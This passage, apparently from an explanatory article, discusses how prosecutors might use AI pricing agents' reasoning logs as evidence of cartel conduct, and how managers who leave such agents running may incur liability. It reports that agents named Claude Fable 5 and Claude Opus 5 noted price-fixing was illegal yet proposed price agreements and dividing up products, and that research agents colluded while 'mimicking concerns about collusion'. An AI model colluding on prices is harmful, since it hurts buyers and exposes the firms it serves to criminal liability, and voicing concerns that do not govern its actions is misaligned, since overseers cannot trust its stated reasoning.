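Prosecutors might then turn to the agent's reasoning log. Soltes says such logs can sometimes be read as resembling mens rea, the "guilty mind" that criminal law requires. Claude Fable 5 remarked that price-fixing is illegal and that a price agreement could pass as "market stabilization." If an employee had written the same remarks in an e-mail, they would be devastating evidence.

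Statements of concern about antitrust law prove less about an agent than they would about a person. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people worry about antitrust law, so it may produce similar sentences that have little influence on what it does. Neves and Bussmann, who ran experiments as staff of Brazil's competition authority, report in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that when their pricing agents could communicate, behaviours emerged such as "mimicking concerns about collusion". Similarly, Claude Opus 5 expressed concern about the Sherman Act but still proposed that the sellers divide up the products. The log also does not show what any person at the firm knew.

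Logs are much better evidence of what happened. They can show that A's agent proposed 22.5 units, that B's agent accepted and that both cut output the next day. Glad argues that software makes cartels easier to detect because queries and changes of settings leave records. More people, including engineers and data scientists, may also know about the arrangement, and the department now pays whistleblowers. It made its first such payment, of $1 million, in January 2026.

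A manager who reads about the deal in a log and leaves the agent running has chosen to continue it, which can also supply the human intent that was missing at first. Avoiding the logs does not necessarily protect a manager. American criminal law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a person believed that something was very probably true and took active steps not to confirm it. Simply never checking the logs would not meet that standard, but switching them off after a warning from an engineer might.
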